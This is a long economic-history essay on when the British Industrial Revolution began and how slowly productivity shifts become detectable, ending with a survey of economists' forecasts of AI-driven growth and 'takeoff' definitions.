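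Between 1760 and 1800 the stock of steam engines grew by 4.3% a year, which was fast for the time. But income from the engines was only about 0.1% of national income, so their growth added just 0.001 × 4.3 = 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. At that share, the stock would have had to double every year to add 0.1 points. In the 2002 estimates, steam's total contribution stayed under 0.01 points a year until 1830.

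Railways changed this. From 1830 to 1860 the stock of railway capital grew by 16.2% a year and earned 0.9% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to labour productivity growth of 0.15 percentage points a year. More efficient railways added 0.05 points and stationary engines 0.04, for a total of 0.24. In his 2004 article Crafts added steamships and extended the accounts to 1910. The table gives both sets of estimates in the same units.

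| Technology | Period | 2002 estimate | 2004 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760 to 1800 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800 to 1830 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830 to 1860 | 0.24 | 0.20 (1830 to 1850), 0.41 (1850 to 1870) |
| Steam, Britain | 1870 to 1910 | none | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899 to 1929 | 0.54 | none |
| Information technology, United States | 1974 to 1990 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

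Steam therefore had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's patent. For most of that time it was expensive. Crafts estimates that a horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Costs fell once engineers could build boilers that safely held high-pressure steam, which let engines do the same work with less than half the coal. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

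Historians could have predicted the slow productivity growth described in the Crafts-Harley view from older work on steam. In 1978 Nicholas von Tunzelmann calculated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% smaller without Watt's engine. Crafts notes that nobody had made the connection.

### Did the wait get shorter?

Crafts's figures of 0.24 for steam, 0.54 for electricity and 0.61 for information technology are not directly comparable, because he did not count the same things for each. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and the machines had to stand where belts could reach them. Electric motors let owners arrange machines in the order of the work. Crafts credits electricity with 0.24 points for such gains elsewhere in the economy, but includes nothing similar for steam or computers. Without those gains, electricity's contribution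 is 0.30, barely above steam's in 1830 to 1860 and below the 0.41 he later found for steam in 1850 to 1870.

His defence is fair for the early period. The famous textile machines were first designed for other sources of power, so steam probably did little to improve them before about 1850. After that, its indirect effects may have been much larger, but nobody has measured them.

The computer figures have a different bias. American statisticians count a faster computer sold at the same price as a larger quantity of computer, and nobody has made that adjustment for steam engines. Crafts reckons the adjustment adds a little less than 0.1 points to each half of the computer estimate. Removing it lowers the estimate from 0.68 to about 0.5, which is still more than steam contributed in its best twenty years.

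The economic historian Robert Fogel would have objected to counting investment in machines as part of a technology's contribution to growth. He argued that without railways, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so only the gain in efficiency should be credited to the new technology. Counted this way, the 2002 estimates are 0.06 percentage points for steam in 1830 to 1860, 0.17 for information technology and 0.30 for electricity. Steam also comes last when the machines are counted, but information technology then ranks above electricity.

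Crafts concludes that the wait for a large effect on growth has shortened. He puts it at about 80 years after Watt's steam engine and about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, and thinks it was short for computers by comparison. The length depends on the starting date. In a 2026 speech, *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly counts from Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry's experiments in the 1830s and gets nearly 100 years for electricity. The count for steam could also start earlier, since Britain had 5,000 horsepower of engines in 1760, before Watt's patent. Steam still seems to have been the slowest, but three technologies are too few to establish a trend. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cautiously infers that artificial intelligence may raise productivity sooner than steam did, though perhaps by less than the most optimistic forecasts.

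A technology can also contribute a great deal to growth without overall growth speeding up. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In Crafts's 2002 accounts, information technology supplied 0.61 of the 1.37 percentage points of yearly growth in American labour productivity between 1974 and 1990, or about 45%. Overall productivity growth was still slower than before 1973 because other sources of growth had weakened. Computers did not raise it until the mid-1990s.

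### Noticing the slowdown of 1973

American labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972 and by 1.5% from 1973 to 1996, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). The slowdown is obvious in these averages, but it was easy to explain away at the time. Productivity usually falls in a recession and rebounds afterwards, and the United States had a deep recession in 1974 and 1975, so a few bad years did not have to mean a lower trend.

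In the estimates that Edge and colleagues collected, the Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It lowered its estimate to 1.5%, the figure economists now accept, only in 1979. The economist George Perry was still very optimistic about long-run growth in 1977, and academic economists did not begin to agree that growth had slowed until the end of the decade.

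The mistake probably harmed the economy. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report a widespread belief that policymakers overestimated how much the economy could produce, set interest rates too low, and so contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed.

### Noticing the speed-up of the 1990s

The next change went the other way. The table shows it in the figures available early in each year. The second column gives labour productivity growth in the year just ended, as published then. The later columns give estimates of long-run growth by the Council, the Congressional Budget Office and a regular survey of professional forecasters, all collected by Edge and colleagues. All figures are in percent a year.

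| Early in | Growth in the year just ended | Council | Budget Office | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1996 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In January 1997, the official figures showed a slowdown, with growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996. Statisticians later raised the 1996 figure to 1.3%, then 2.5%, then 2.7%. Late in 1999 they also changed how they measured output. This raised output growth by 0.4 points a year for 1987 to 1994 but by only 0.2 points a year for 1995 to 1998, which by itself made the speed-up look smaller. Even so, forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by 0.7 points between early 1999 and early 2000. When surveyed, they attributed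 only about 0.2 points of that increase to the new method.

Bad data caused only part of the delay. Edge and colleagues applied a simple rule that imitates forecasters to two sets of figures. With the figures available at the time, the growth estimate dips in 1997 but rises overall from 1.3% in 1995 to 2.2% in 2001. With the figures as revised by 2004, it does not dip, but it rises only from 1.7% to 2.0%. Even with accurate data, someone following the rule would have raised their estimate by only 0.3 points in six years.

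Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, reach the same conclusion from 408 successive versions of the official labour productivity series and 32 of the TFP series. Revisions add to the uncertainty, often years after the first release, but most changes in the estimated trend come from data on growth in later years. In an extreme case, the Budget Office first put trend TFP growth for 2010 at 1.2%, later cut it to 0.6%, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0%. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 stayed close to 3% throughout, but economists changed their minds about how much of that growth was temporary.

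### Stories from firms

Some people anticipated the speed-up without good national figures. For *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, Anderson and Kliesen (2010) read the transcripts of the committee that sets American interest rates. Its members often passed on reports from businesses that conflicted with the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. In December 1992 Alan Greenspan, then chairman, argued that better software was at last letting firms reorganize their work. The staff's forecasts still missed the acceleration that began in 1995. According to the San Francisco Fed, by 1996 Greenspan distrusted the official productivity numbers because they did not fit the surge in computer investment. The committee held off raising interest rates, and the revised data later supported that decision.

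An earlier case in the transcripts complicates the usual lesson of this story, which is to listen to businesses. In 1984 Frank Morris, president of the Boston Fed, said that the boom in business investment was almost all in electronics and that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new equipment. The staff kept to its forecast of about 1.25% a year. Productivity grew by 1.4% a year over the 1980s, so the staff was right. Reports from firms can show gains years before the statistics do, but the reports from 1984 and 1992 sounded much alike, and the committee had no way to tell which boom would spread through the economy.

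### What a better model could do

Kahn and Rich tried to use statistics to identify changes in growth as quickly as narrative accounts do. Their model has two states, with trend growth of 2.9% and 1.3%, and combines output per hour with real hourly pay and real consumption per hour worked. Growth theory implies that the three should share a long-run trend, so a change in all of them at once is less likely to be due to chance. An early version of the work, *Tracking the new economy*, found that productivity data alone did not give enough evidence of a change of state.

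Kahn and Rich then fed the model only the data available in each year. They date the shift to faster growth to 1997, and the model gave clear signs of it in 1998 and near certainty in 1999. By their account, it was only during the 2001 recession, when productivity held up although output fell, that most economists accepted that the faster growth would last.

This is impressive, but the model did not exist in 1998, and Kahn and Rich designed it after the speed-up it detects so well. The next change in growth was a fairer test. In mid-2005, slow growth in pay raised the model's probability of a low-growth state. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, the probability fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". The Cleveland Fed article, which they wrote with a colleague, now dates a slowdown to 2005, so the alarm was right. The model clearly detected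 the slowdown only in 2007, again about two years late.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a similar two-state model to the 1990s. With data only through the end of 1997, the probability of high growth was rising but well short of certainty, and it was higher for labour productivity than for TFP. The model used revised data, so the real uncertainty in 1997 was greater. For the end of 2025, it gives a 57% probability of high growth in labour productivity and 21% in TFP. The Fed's economists see a resemblance to the mid-1990s. The gap between the two measures also fits a false start, because heavy investment can raise labour productivity by giving workers more equipment, even if the economy doesn't become more efficient.

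### The arithmetic of waiting

The square-root rule for averages explains most of these delays. Suppose an economy's growth rate rises for good by d points. Each year's figure also strays from the trend because of weather, recessions and errors, with a standard deviation of s points, and each year's deviation is independent of the last. After n years the typical error of the average is s/√n. The average is expected to stand two such errors above the old rate when

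d = 2s/√n, which gives n = (2s/d)²

An observer who runs the test in that year has an even chance of passing it, because random variation is as likely to push the average below the line as above it. The wait is about 2.7 times as long for a nine-in-ten chance.

| Yearly noise, s | Lasting shift, d | Years to even odds | Years to nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 144 | 388 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 43 |
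| 2 | 5 | 0.64 | 1.7 |

Because the ratio of noise to shift is squared, halving the shift makes the wait four times as long. The first row may be close to Britain's case. Growth in output per worker rose by a little under half a percentage point after 1780. If harvests and wars moved it by three points in a typical year, even perfect accounts would not have had an even chance of passing the test until 1924. In the last row the wait is less than a year, and the first annual figure has about a 69% chance of passing.

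Observers at the Great Exhibition did not have to wait until 1924 to recognize the change, because they could compare Britain with its neighbours and look at single industries instead of national growth rates. Pereira estimates that trend growth in cotton yarn rose from 3.1% to 7.9% a year in 1781. Even if growth typically strayed from trend by ten percentage points in a year, the formula gives (20/4.8)², or about 17 years, to detect that rise. A change can show up in one industry's figures generations before it shows up in the national total, though this does not prove that the rest of the economy will follow.

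The formula also fits the American experience. Kahn and Rich report that quarterly productivity growth, expressed as a yearly rate, has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. The two growth states in their model are 1.6 points apart, so detecting a shift from output per hour alone takes about (8/1.6)² = 25 quarters, or a little over six years. Adding pay and consumption to the model cut that to about two years.

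Real waits are usually longer than the formula suggests, because it treats each year's noise as independent. Booms and slumps last, so Goto and colleagues build a lasting cycle into their model. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, the 16 years in the second row become about 48. Bad harvests have the opposite effect, because a normal crop the next year reverses the fall and the two errors largely cancel.

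If the one-point rise in the second row instead arrives gradually, in equal steps over twenty years, the chance of detecting it reaches 50% about 33 years after it begins. The formula also assumes that the observer knows the old growth rate and the date of the change. Someone who has to search for the date needs to see average growth about three standard errors above the old rate, rather than two, which raises the wait for a 50% chance of detecting a sudden rise from 16 years to 36.

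Edge and colleagues searched for a break in American productivity growth from 1948 to 2003, a period that includes both the slowdown and the speed-up. For businesses outside farming, they found about a 10% chance that so large a break would appear by luck, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. One reason may be that their test allows for only one break, while growth changed twice, in opposite directions. When they included farms, the chance fell to about 1%.

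## 2010 to 2025: new evidence moves the start both earlier and later

Edge and colleagues could not be sure they had found a break even with 55 years of good American data. Historians of Britain have used poorer records that cover a much longer period. In 2010 Broadberry and van Leeuwen released a yearly GDP series that began in 1700, and in 2015 Broadberry and four co-authors published a book that extended it back to 1270. Other researchers worked out when people left farming, and Bouscasse and colleagues used wages to date the start of productivity growth. These studies date the first signs of growth to the seventeenth century, but they also confirm that income per head did not grow by more than 1% a year until after 1830.

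### Output and income from 1270

England has unusually rich medieval farm records. On many manors the reeve, who managed the lord's own farm, had to write a yearly account of its crops and animals, and enough accounts survive to estimate harvests from 1270 to 1492. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains that he and his co-authors used these accounts, then probate inventories, which list what farmers owned when they died, for 1553 to 1720, and farmers' account books after 1720. They multiplied the acres under each crop by the yield per acre, and did much the same for animals. No comparable records cover the sixty years between the manor accounts and the inventories, so they estimated how much food people would have bought at the prices and wages of the time.

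For industry, the researchers used customs records of wool and cloth exports, a reconstruction of all the blast furnaces, and tin duty payments. They measured building partly by cathedral construction. Services are the weakest part, because they had to assume housing and domestic service grew in line with population. To combine the sectors, they started from each one's value added in 1841, worked backwards with output and prices, and updated the weights roughly every fifty years.

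The table gives their growth rates in percent a year, for England before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

| Period | GDP | Population | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s to 1400s | −0.30 | −1.06 | 0.76 |
| 1400s to 1450s | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1450s to 1500s | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1500s to 1550s | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.14 |
| 1550s to 1600s | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1600s to 1650s | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
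| 1650s to 1700 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| 1700 to 1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1750s to 1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 1800s to 1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 |

Income per head grew fastest in the half-centuries after the Black Death and after the Civil War, and slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century. After the plague, it rose because population fell faster than output, but in the nineteenth century it rose while population was growing at 1.34% a year. The economist Simon Kuznets thought that modern growth required income per head and population to rise together for a long time, and on these figures they have done so without interruption only since 1700.

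Broadberry dates a new phase of growth to around 1650. Growth slowed from 0.82% a year to 0.19% after 1700, which counts against calling 1650 the start of a growth regime. But earlier spells of growth had given way to decline, as E. L. Jones observed, and this one did not. Income per head fell in four of the eight periods between the 1270s and the 1650s, and in none afterwards. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution had less to do with growing faster than with avoiding periods of shrinking.

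### How far the new figures confirm Crafts and Harley

Broadberry and van Leeuwen compared their results for the years after 1700 with those of Crafts and Harley. Growth is in percent a year. The last column uses ten-year averages at the start and end of each period, while the others use single years.

| Period | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, new series | GDP per head, new series | GDP per head, ten-year averages |
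|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 to 1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1760 to 1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1780 to 1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1801 to 1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1830 to 1870 | none | 2.40 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

From 1700 to 1830, GDP grows by 1.06% a year in the old figures and 1.04% in the new ones. They agree partly because Broadberry and van Leeuwen took most of their industrial series from earlier work by Crafts, Harley and their colleagues. Agriculture is a better test, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen rebuilt that series from farm records. They found that agriculture grew by 0.74% a year from 1760 to 1780, where Crafts and Harley had a near standstill of 0.13%. This changes the path of growth but not the conclusion that it accelerated slowly.

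The last two columns can give different start dates. Suppose the onset is when growth in income per head rises 50% above its rate before 1760, the test that the invented country's historians used. In the single-year figures, growth passes that mark after 1780, drops below it after 1801 and passes it again only after 1830. In the ten-year averages, it passes the mark after 1780 and stays above it. A historian could defend either 1780 or 1830 from the same series, depending on how they treat a few unusual years.

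### When people left farming

Evidence about work points to an earlier date. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, Wallis, Colson and Chilosi estimated in 2018 that the share of workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long, large fall around 1600. Leigh Shaw-Taylor's team at Cambridge found that farming's share of male workers fell by about a third between 1600 and 1740. Broadberry puts farming's share of the whole labour force at 58.1% in 1522, 38.9% in 1700, 36.8% in 1759, 31.7% in 1801 and 23.5% in 1841.

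If farming's share of the workforce began to fall in 1600, it fell by about 0.19 percentage points a year during the seventeenth century. Between 1801 and 1841, with factories and railways, it fell by about 0.2 points a year. By this measure, the workforce shifted out of farming about as fast in the seventeenth century as at the height of the Industrial Revolution.

It did much less for productivity. In Broadberry's figures, output per worker in industry grew by only 0.07% a year between 1522 and 1700, and by 0.13% even if all of that growth came after 1600. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi found that output per worker began to rise in farming, industry and services around 1600, but they used the GDP and population figures from Broadberry's project, so that part of their result is not independent evidence.

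The same discovery implies that output per worker grew faster during the later Industrial Revolution. Broadberry puts industry's share of workers at 33.9% in 1759 and 36.4% in 1801. Over those years industrial output grew by 1.54% a year and the industrial workforce by 0.97%, so output per worker grew by 0.57%. If only 24% of workers had been in industry in 1759, the industrial workforce would have grown by about 1.8% a year, faster than output, and output per worker would have fallen while the great inventions were spreading.

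In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* (2014), Crafts revised his estimates for this reason. He accepted that mid-eighteenth-century Britain was considerably more industrial than earlier work had assumed. This implies that output per industrial worker grew faster than he and others had believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than older writers had claimed. He judged that the Crafts-Harley view survived in most important respects. The occupational evidence therefore moves the change in people's work back to about 1600, but does not change the dating of the rise in industrial productivity to after the middle of the eighteenth century.

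### Reading productivity from wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson needed no output records to date the start of productivity growth. They used the relation between wages and the number of workers, which economists call the labour demand curve. Because land is limited, as in Ricardo's village, wages fall along this curve as the population grows. In the simplest version used by Bouscasse and colleagues,

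w = φ − αl + a

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l of the number of workers and a of productivity, and φ is a constant. The slope α measures how far wages fall when there are more workers. A rise in productivity lifts the whole curve, so that employers can pay more at every population. Anyone who knows wages, population and α can work out a.

The three economists estimated α from the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to the economy. Fitting a line to all the data would not work, because a rise in productivity raises wages and then, as people live longer and marry earlier, raises the population too. The economists compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague. The comparison gives a slope of 0.70, so if the number of workers falls by a third, wages rise by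 about a third.

Once the slope is known, any change in wages that the curve doesn't predict from population is counted as a change in productivity. If the population doubles and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by 62%, since 2 to the power 0.7 is 1.62. They used the economic historian Gregory Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers, and took population mostly from village, manor and parish records.

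They allowed growth to change twice. They fixed the second change at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and used the data to estimate when the first one came, anywhere from 1550 to 1800. Productivity did not grow before the first change, which most likely came in 1600. There is a 60% probability that it came before the Civil War began in 1642, and a 73% probability that it came before 1680.

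The second figure bears on a well-known theory that credits growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown and made property safer. If productivity was already growing by 1600, the theory cannot explain how growth began. The odds against it are a little under three to one, which strongly supports an earlier start but leaves room for doubt. Broadberry's growth accounts, based on output records, show TFP falling by 0.19% a year between the 1450s and the 1640s, then rising by 0.49% a year until the 1690s. He and Bouscasse and colleagues agree that productivity turned upwards in the seventeenth century, but he dates the turn about forty years later.

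"Productivity" here includes gains from foreign trade and colonies, enclosure, and the sale of monastery lands under Henry VIII. If employers lost power over workers, that would also count as productivity growth, although the economists think the bias is small. A start in 1600 means that something began to raise what a worker could earn, but the wage data do not show what it was.

### Why the 1810 break shrinks

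In the simplest model, growth rises from 4% a decade after 1600 to 19% a decade after 1810, which looks like an industrial revolution in the old sense. Adding capital to the model lowers these rates to 3% and 16%. Most of the remaining jump disappears once the model also allows land to matter less after 1760.

The reason is that the population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land limited output as tightly as it did in the Middle Ages, so many extra workers should have pushed wages down sharply. Wages rose, so productivity in the model must have grown enormously. But rents rose only modestly, which suggests that the limit had loosened. Labour and capital grew very quickly after 1760, and if farmland had still been as necessary to production, competition for it would have pushed rents up with them.

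Bouscasse and colleagues use rents and the capital stock to estimate how much output would rise with 1% more land. Their estimate is 0.54% before 1760 and falls to 0.29% by 1860. At 0.54%, productivity had to rise by about 92% between 1740 and 1860 just to stop wages from falling, while at 0.29% a rise of 42% would have been enough. When the model allows for this decline, productivity grows by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5% a decade after 1810.

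The economists acknowledge that the economy grew just as fast in both versions. Whether to call its reduced dependence on land "productivity growth" or "structural change" depends on how detailed a model one prefers. Allowing for error, they estimate that productivity grew 1% to 4% a decade before 1810 and 3% to 8% after it. These ranges overlap slightly, so the final model leaves some doubt about how much productivity growth sped up.

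It remains uncertain why land's role in production declined and when the decline began. The economists attribute it to the steam engine, yet Crafts found that steam's effect on productivity was small and long delayed. Burning coal for heat fits the early dates better, since coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales by 1700. If coal heat was the cause, land's role had probably begun to shrink well before 1760. The model can't account for an earlier decline because it holds land's role constant until 1760, when the capital figures begin. If the decline did start earlier, the estimate of growth after 1600 is too high, though the error is smaller than the one after 1810 because the population grew slowly before 1740.

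### Clark's series, which has no start

Clark's estimates of English productivity are the main alternative. He averaged what workers, land and capital earned, as Antràs and Voth did for a shorter period, and went back to 1209. His series has productivity no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, so it shows no onset before the railways. In contrast, Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity rose 96% between 1500 and 1850, and Robert Allen estimates a 162% rise for farming alone.

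There are good reasons to doubt Clark's result. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series were "quite inexplicable" unless errors in the data caused them. The best-known version of the series, published in 2010, showed a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550 because of an error he later corrected. Broadberry objects that Clark assumed the number of days people worked per year stayed constant, when other research finds that they worked many more by 1800 than after the plague. If so, much of the growth in yearly income would not show up in daily wages.

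That objection also applies to Bouscasse and colleagues, whose main estimate makes the same assumption. They also estimated the model with a rising number of working days. The extra labour pushes wages down, so the model requires more productivity growth to explain the same wages. The rates become 3% and 6%, but the date of 1600 does not change.

### Three versions of one paper

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's account of the Industrial Revolution changed as they revised their work. The table compares the main estimate in three versions.

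| Version | Second change in growth | Role of land | Days worked | Growth per decade after 1600 | Growth per decade after the second change | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 1810, estimated | Constant | Rising | 4% | 18% | 440% higher |
| March 2023 | 1760s, assumed | Shrinks after 1760 | Rising | 3% | 6% | 130% higher |
| September 2024 | 1810, assumed | Shrinks after 1760 | Constant | 2% | 5% | 96% higher |

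In 2021 Bouscasse and colleagues chose both dates by statistical fit, and the only alternative to 1810 that they could not clearly reject was 1800. Their main model left out capital. They wrote that their results supported "the notion that the Industrial Revolution was revolutionary", and said they were closer to Deane and Cole than to Crafts and Harley.

In the 2023 version, Bouscasse and colleagues added capital and let land's role shrink. They set the second change at 1760, partly because that was the traditional date, so the new growth rate begins in the 1770s. This added several slow decades to the later period. Growth after the change was 10% a decade with land's role held constant and 6% with it shrinking.

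In 2024 the economists returned the second date to 1810, took the slope from the Black Death instead of estimating it from the whole period, and assumed constant working days. Without the adjustment for land, growth after 1810 would again have been rapid, at 16%. The published 2025 article gives the same rates as the 2024 version. The second date therefore moved from 1810 to about 1770 and back without new evidence about when growth accelerated, because after 2021 they assumed the date.

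The final rate of 5% a decade is about 0.5% a year, almost exactly what Antràs and Voth found for 1801 to 1831. The 2021 rate was higher than Feinstein's old estimate of 1.3% a year. In three years the same economists moved their estimate from the high end of the old dispute to the low end, mainly because they allowed for capital and land.

The estimated date stayed at 1600 through every revision, but became less certain. In 2021 the statistical fit clearly rejected any first break after 1640. The 2023 version gave about a one in five chance of no break before 1770. It also tested a model that allowed only one change in growth, which gave a 54% probability that the change came in the decades around 1600 and a 39% probability that it came in those around 1810.

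### The range of start dates

The table lists the main proposals from 1600 onwards. Nef's sixteenth-century start is earlier still.

| Start | Criterion | Data | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1600 | Productivity begins to grow | Builders' wages and population | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| About 1600 | Workers begin to leave farming | Farming's share of workers | Wallis, Colson and Chilosi |
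| About 1650 | Income per head enters a new phase of growth | Yearly GDP from 1270 | Broadberry |
| About 1740 | Industrial output starts to speed up | Output by industry from 1700 | Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
| 1760 | The great inventions begin | Histories of industry and technology | Toynbee, Ashton |
| 1773 to 1781 | The trend of industrial output breaks | Industrial output indices | Pereira, Crafts and Mills |
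| About 1780 | Income per head speeds up | Yearly GDP from 1700 | Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
| 1785 | Output per head grows three times as fast | Trade and population as proxies | Deane and Cole |
| About 1800 | TFP speeds up modestly | Wages, rents and the cost of capital | Antràs and Voth |
| 1810 | Productivity growth speeds up for a second time | Builders' wages and population | Bouscasse and colleagues, 2021 version |
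| After 1830 | Income per head grows by more than 1% a year | Yearly GDP from 1700 | Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
| After 1830 | TFP growth nears its peak, in the third quarter of the century | Growth accounts with revised data | Crafts |

The dates span about 230 years, and the choice of criterion alone can produce a range of 180 years. Broadberry and his co-authors produced one connected set of accounts, which gives a start date of 1650, 1740, 1780 or after 1830, depending on whether the criterion is income per head or industrial output and how fast growth has to be.

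In most cases, the range of dates is much narrower when the criterion is the same. Dates based on industrial output run from about 1740 to 1781. Dates based on a clear rise in the growth of income per head run from 1780 to 1830, and most of that gap comes from how unusual years are treated.

Better data made the largest difference by covering earlier years. Antràs and Voth's series begins in 1770, so they could not have found a start in 1600. The accounts that begin in 1700 have the same limit, so historians who relied on them argued about the eighteenth century.

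Productivity is the exception, because researchers who ask the same question about the same centuries still disagree. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it grew from 1600, Broadberry finds growth from the 1640s, and Clark finds no lasting gain by 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues use the same builders' wages as Clark. The two studies differ in their treatment and weighting of rents and the return on capital, so more wage records would not settle the disagreement.

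## The Industrial Revolution as a model for robot-driven growth, 2000 to 2026

Around 2000, while historians were revising the date of the Industrial Revolution, a separate group of researchers began using it to forecast whether growth could jump again, and how fast. Their forecasts depend on how large the earlier change was and how long it took, so the historians' uncertainty carries over into them.

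### A sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes two million years of world output as a few successive modes, each with a steady growth rate. In the 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy and takes over because it grows faster, as in Mokyr's two-sector arithmetic but on a world scale.

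Hanson dated each growth mode from the point when it became the largest part of world output. When he added the modes together, industry became the largest in 1903. When he let farming and industry help each other grow, it did so only in 2020. Both versions missed the data by less than 2% on average, so the same data are consistent with dates 117 years apart, both more than 140 years after 1760. The simple sum also needed an extra mode that doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730. Hanson could find no meaning for it except that it made the transition gradual enough to fit the data.

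Hanson then tested what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The other version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right, but it put the transition around 2060. Hanson concluded that such models estimate the speed of a new mode better than its timing.

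Each mode had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is similar, world output would double every one to two weeks, or within days according to Hanson's final version. He imagined the new mode first showing in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous level (from 4% to 4.24%, say). The year before, it raises the rate by less than 0.4% of that level, too little to detect. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This forecast rests on three earlier jumps, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output.

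David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted similar data without any modes. In his equation the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster (2 to the power 0.55 is 1.46). The agricultural and industrial revolutions then become "gentle undulations" on one accelerating curve, and it makes no sense to ask when the Industrial Revolution began. But the curve also reaches infinite output, most likely around 2047, which is impossible. Roodman takes this as a sign that output may yet grow greatly or collapse. He also acknowledges that American income per head has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which is hard to reconcile with continual acceleration.

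### Definitions of a takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone with output figures could apply. He predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output most recently doubled between 2000 and 2019, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be about five times as fast as recent growth. He expected it because a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually arrives first, and a slightly worse version of a very capable AI would already change the economy. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern.

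In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo tested the definition by looking for historical periods when output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another in the six thousand years before that, when farming spread. By this test the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. Estimates of world output in 4000 BC are little more than guesses about population, so the two exceptions are weak evidence that a fast takeoff has ever happened.

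Whether a takeoff counts as slow depends mainly on how quickly the new sector grows. The discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple case in which AI can replace people completely and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes total output from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which was enough, with a little ordinary growth, to double the economy. So this case just qualifies as slow. If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when it was only a third of human output, and the economy would not have doubled beforehand.

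Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the approach in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. If he is right, a test based on output would give no warning.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as industrialization did for the world. They called growth explosive if world output in one year exceeded its highest previous level by more than 30%. Comparing output with its previous peak avoids counting a recovery from a disaster as explosive growth. Rising wages in England after the plague can similarly mislead anyone who dates growth by income per head. They examined nine objections, including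 regulation and a preference for goods made by people, and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

### Why labour limits growth, and what robots would change

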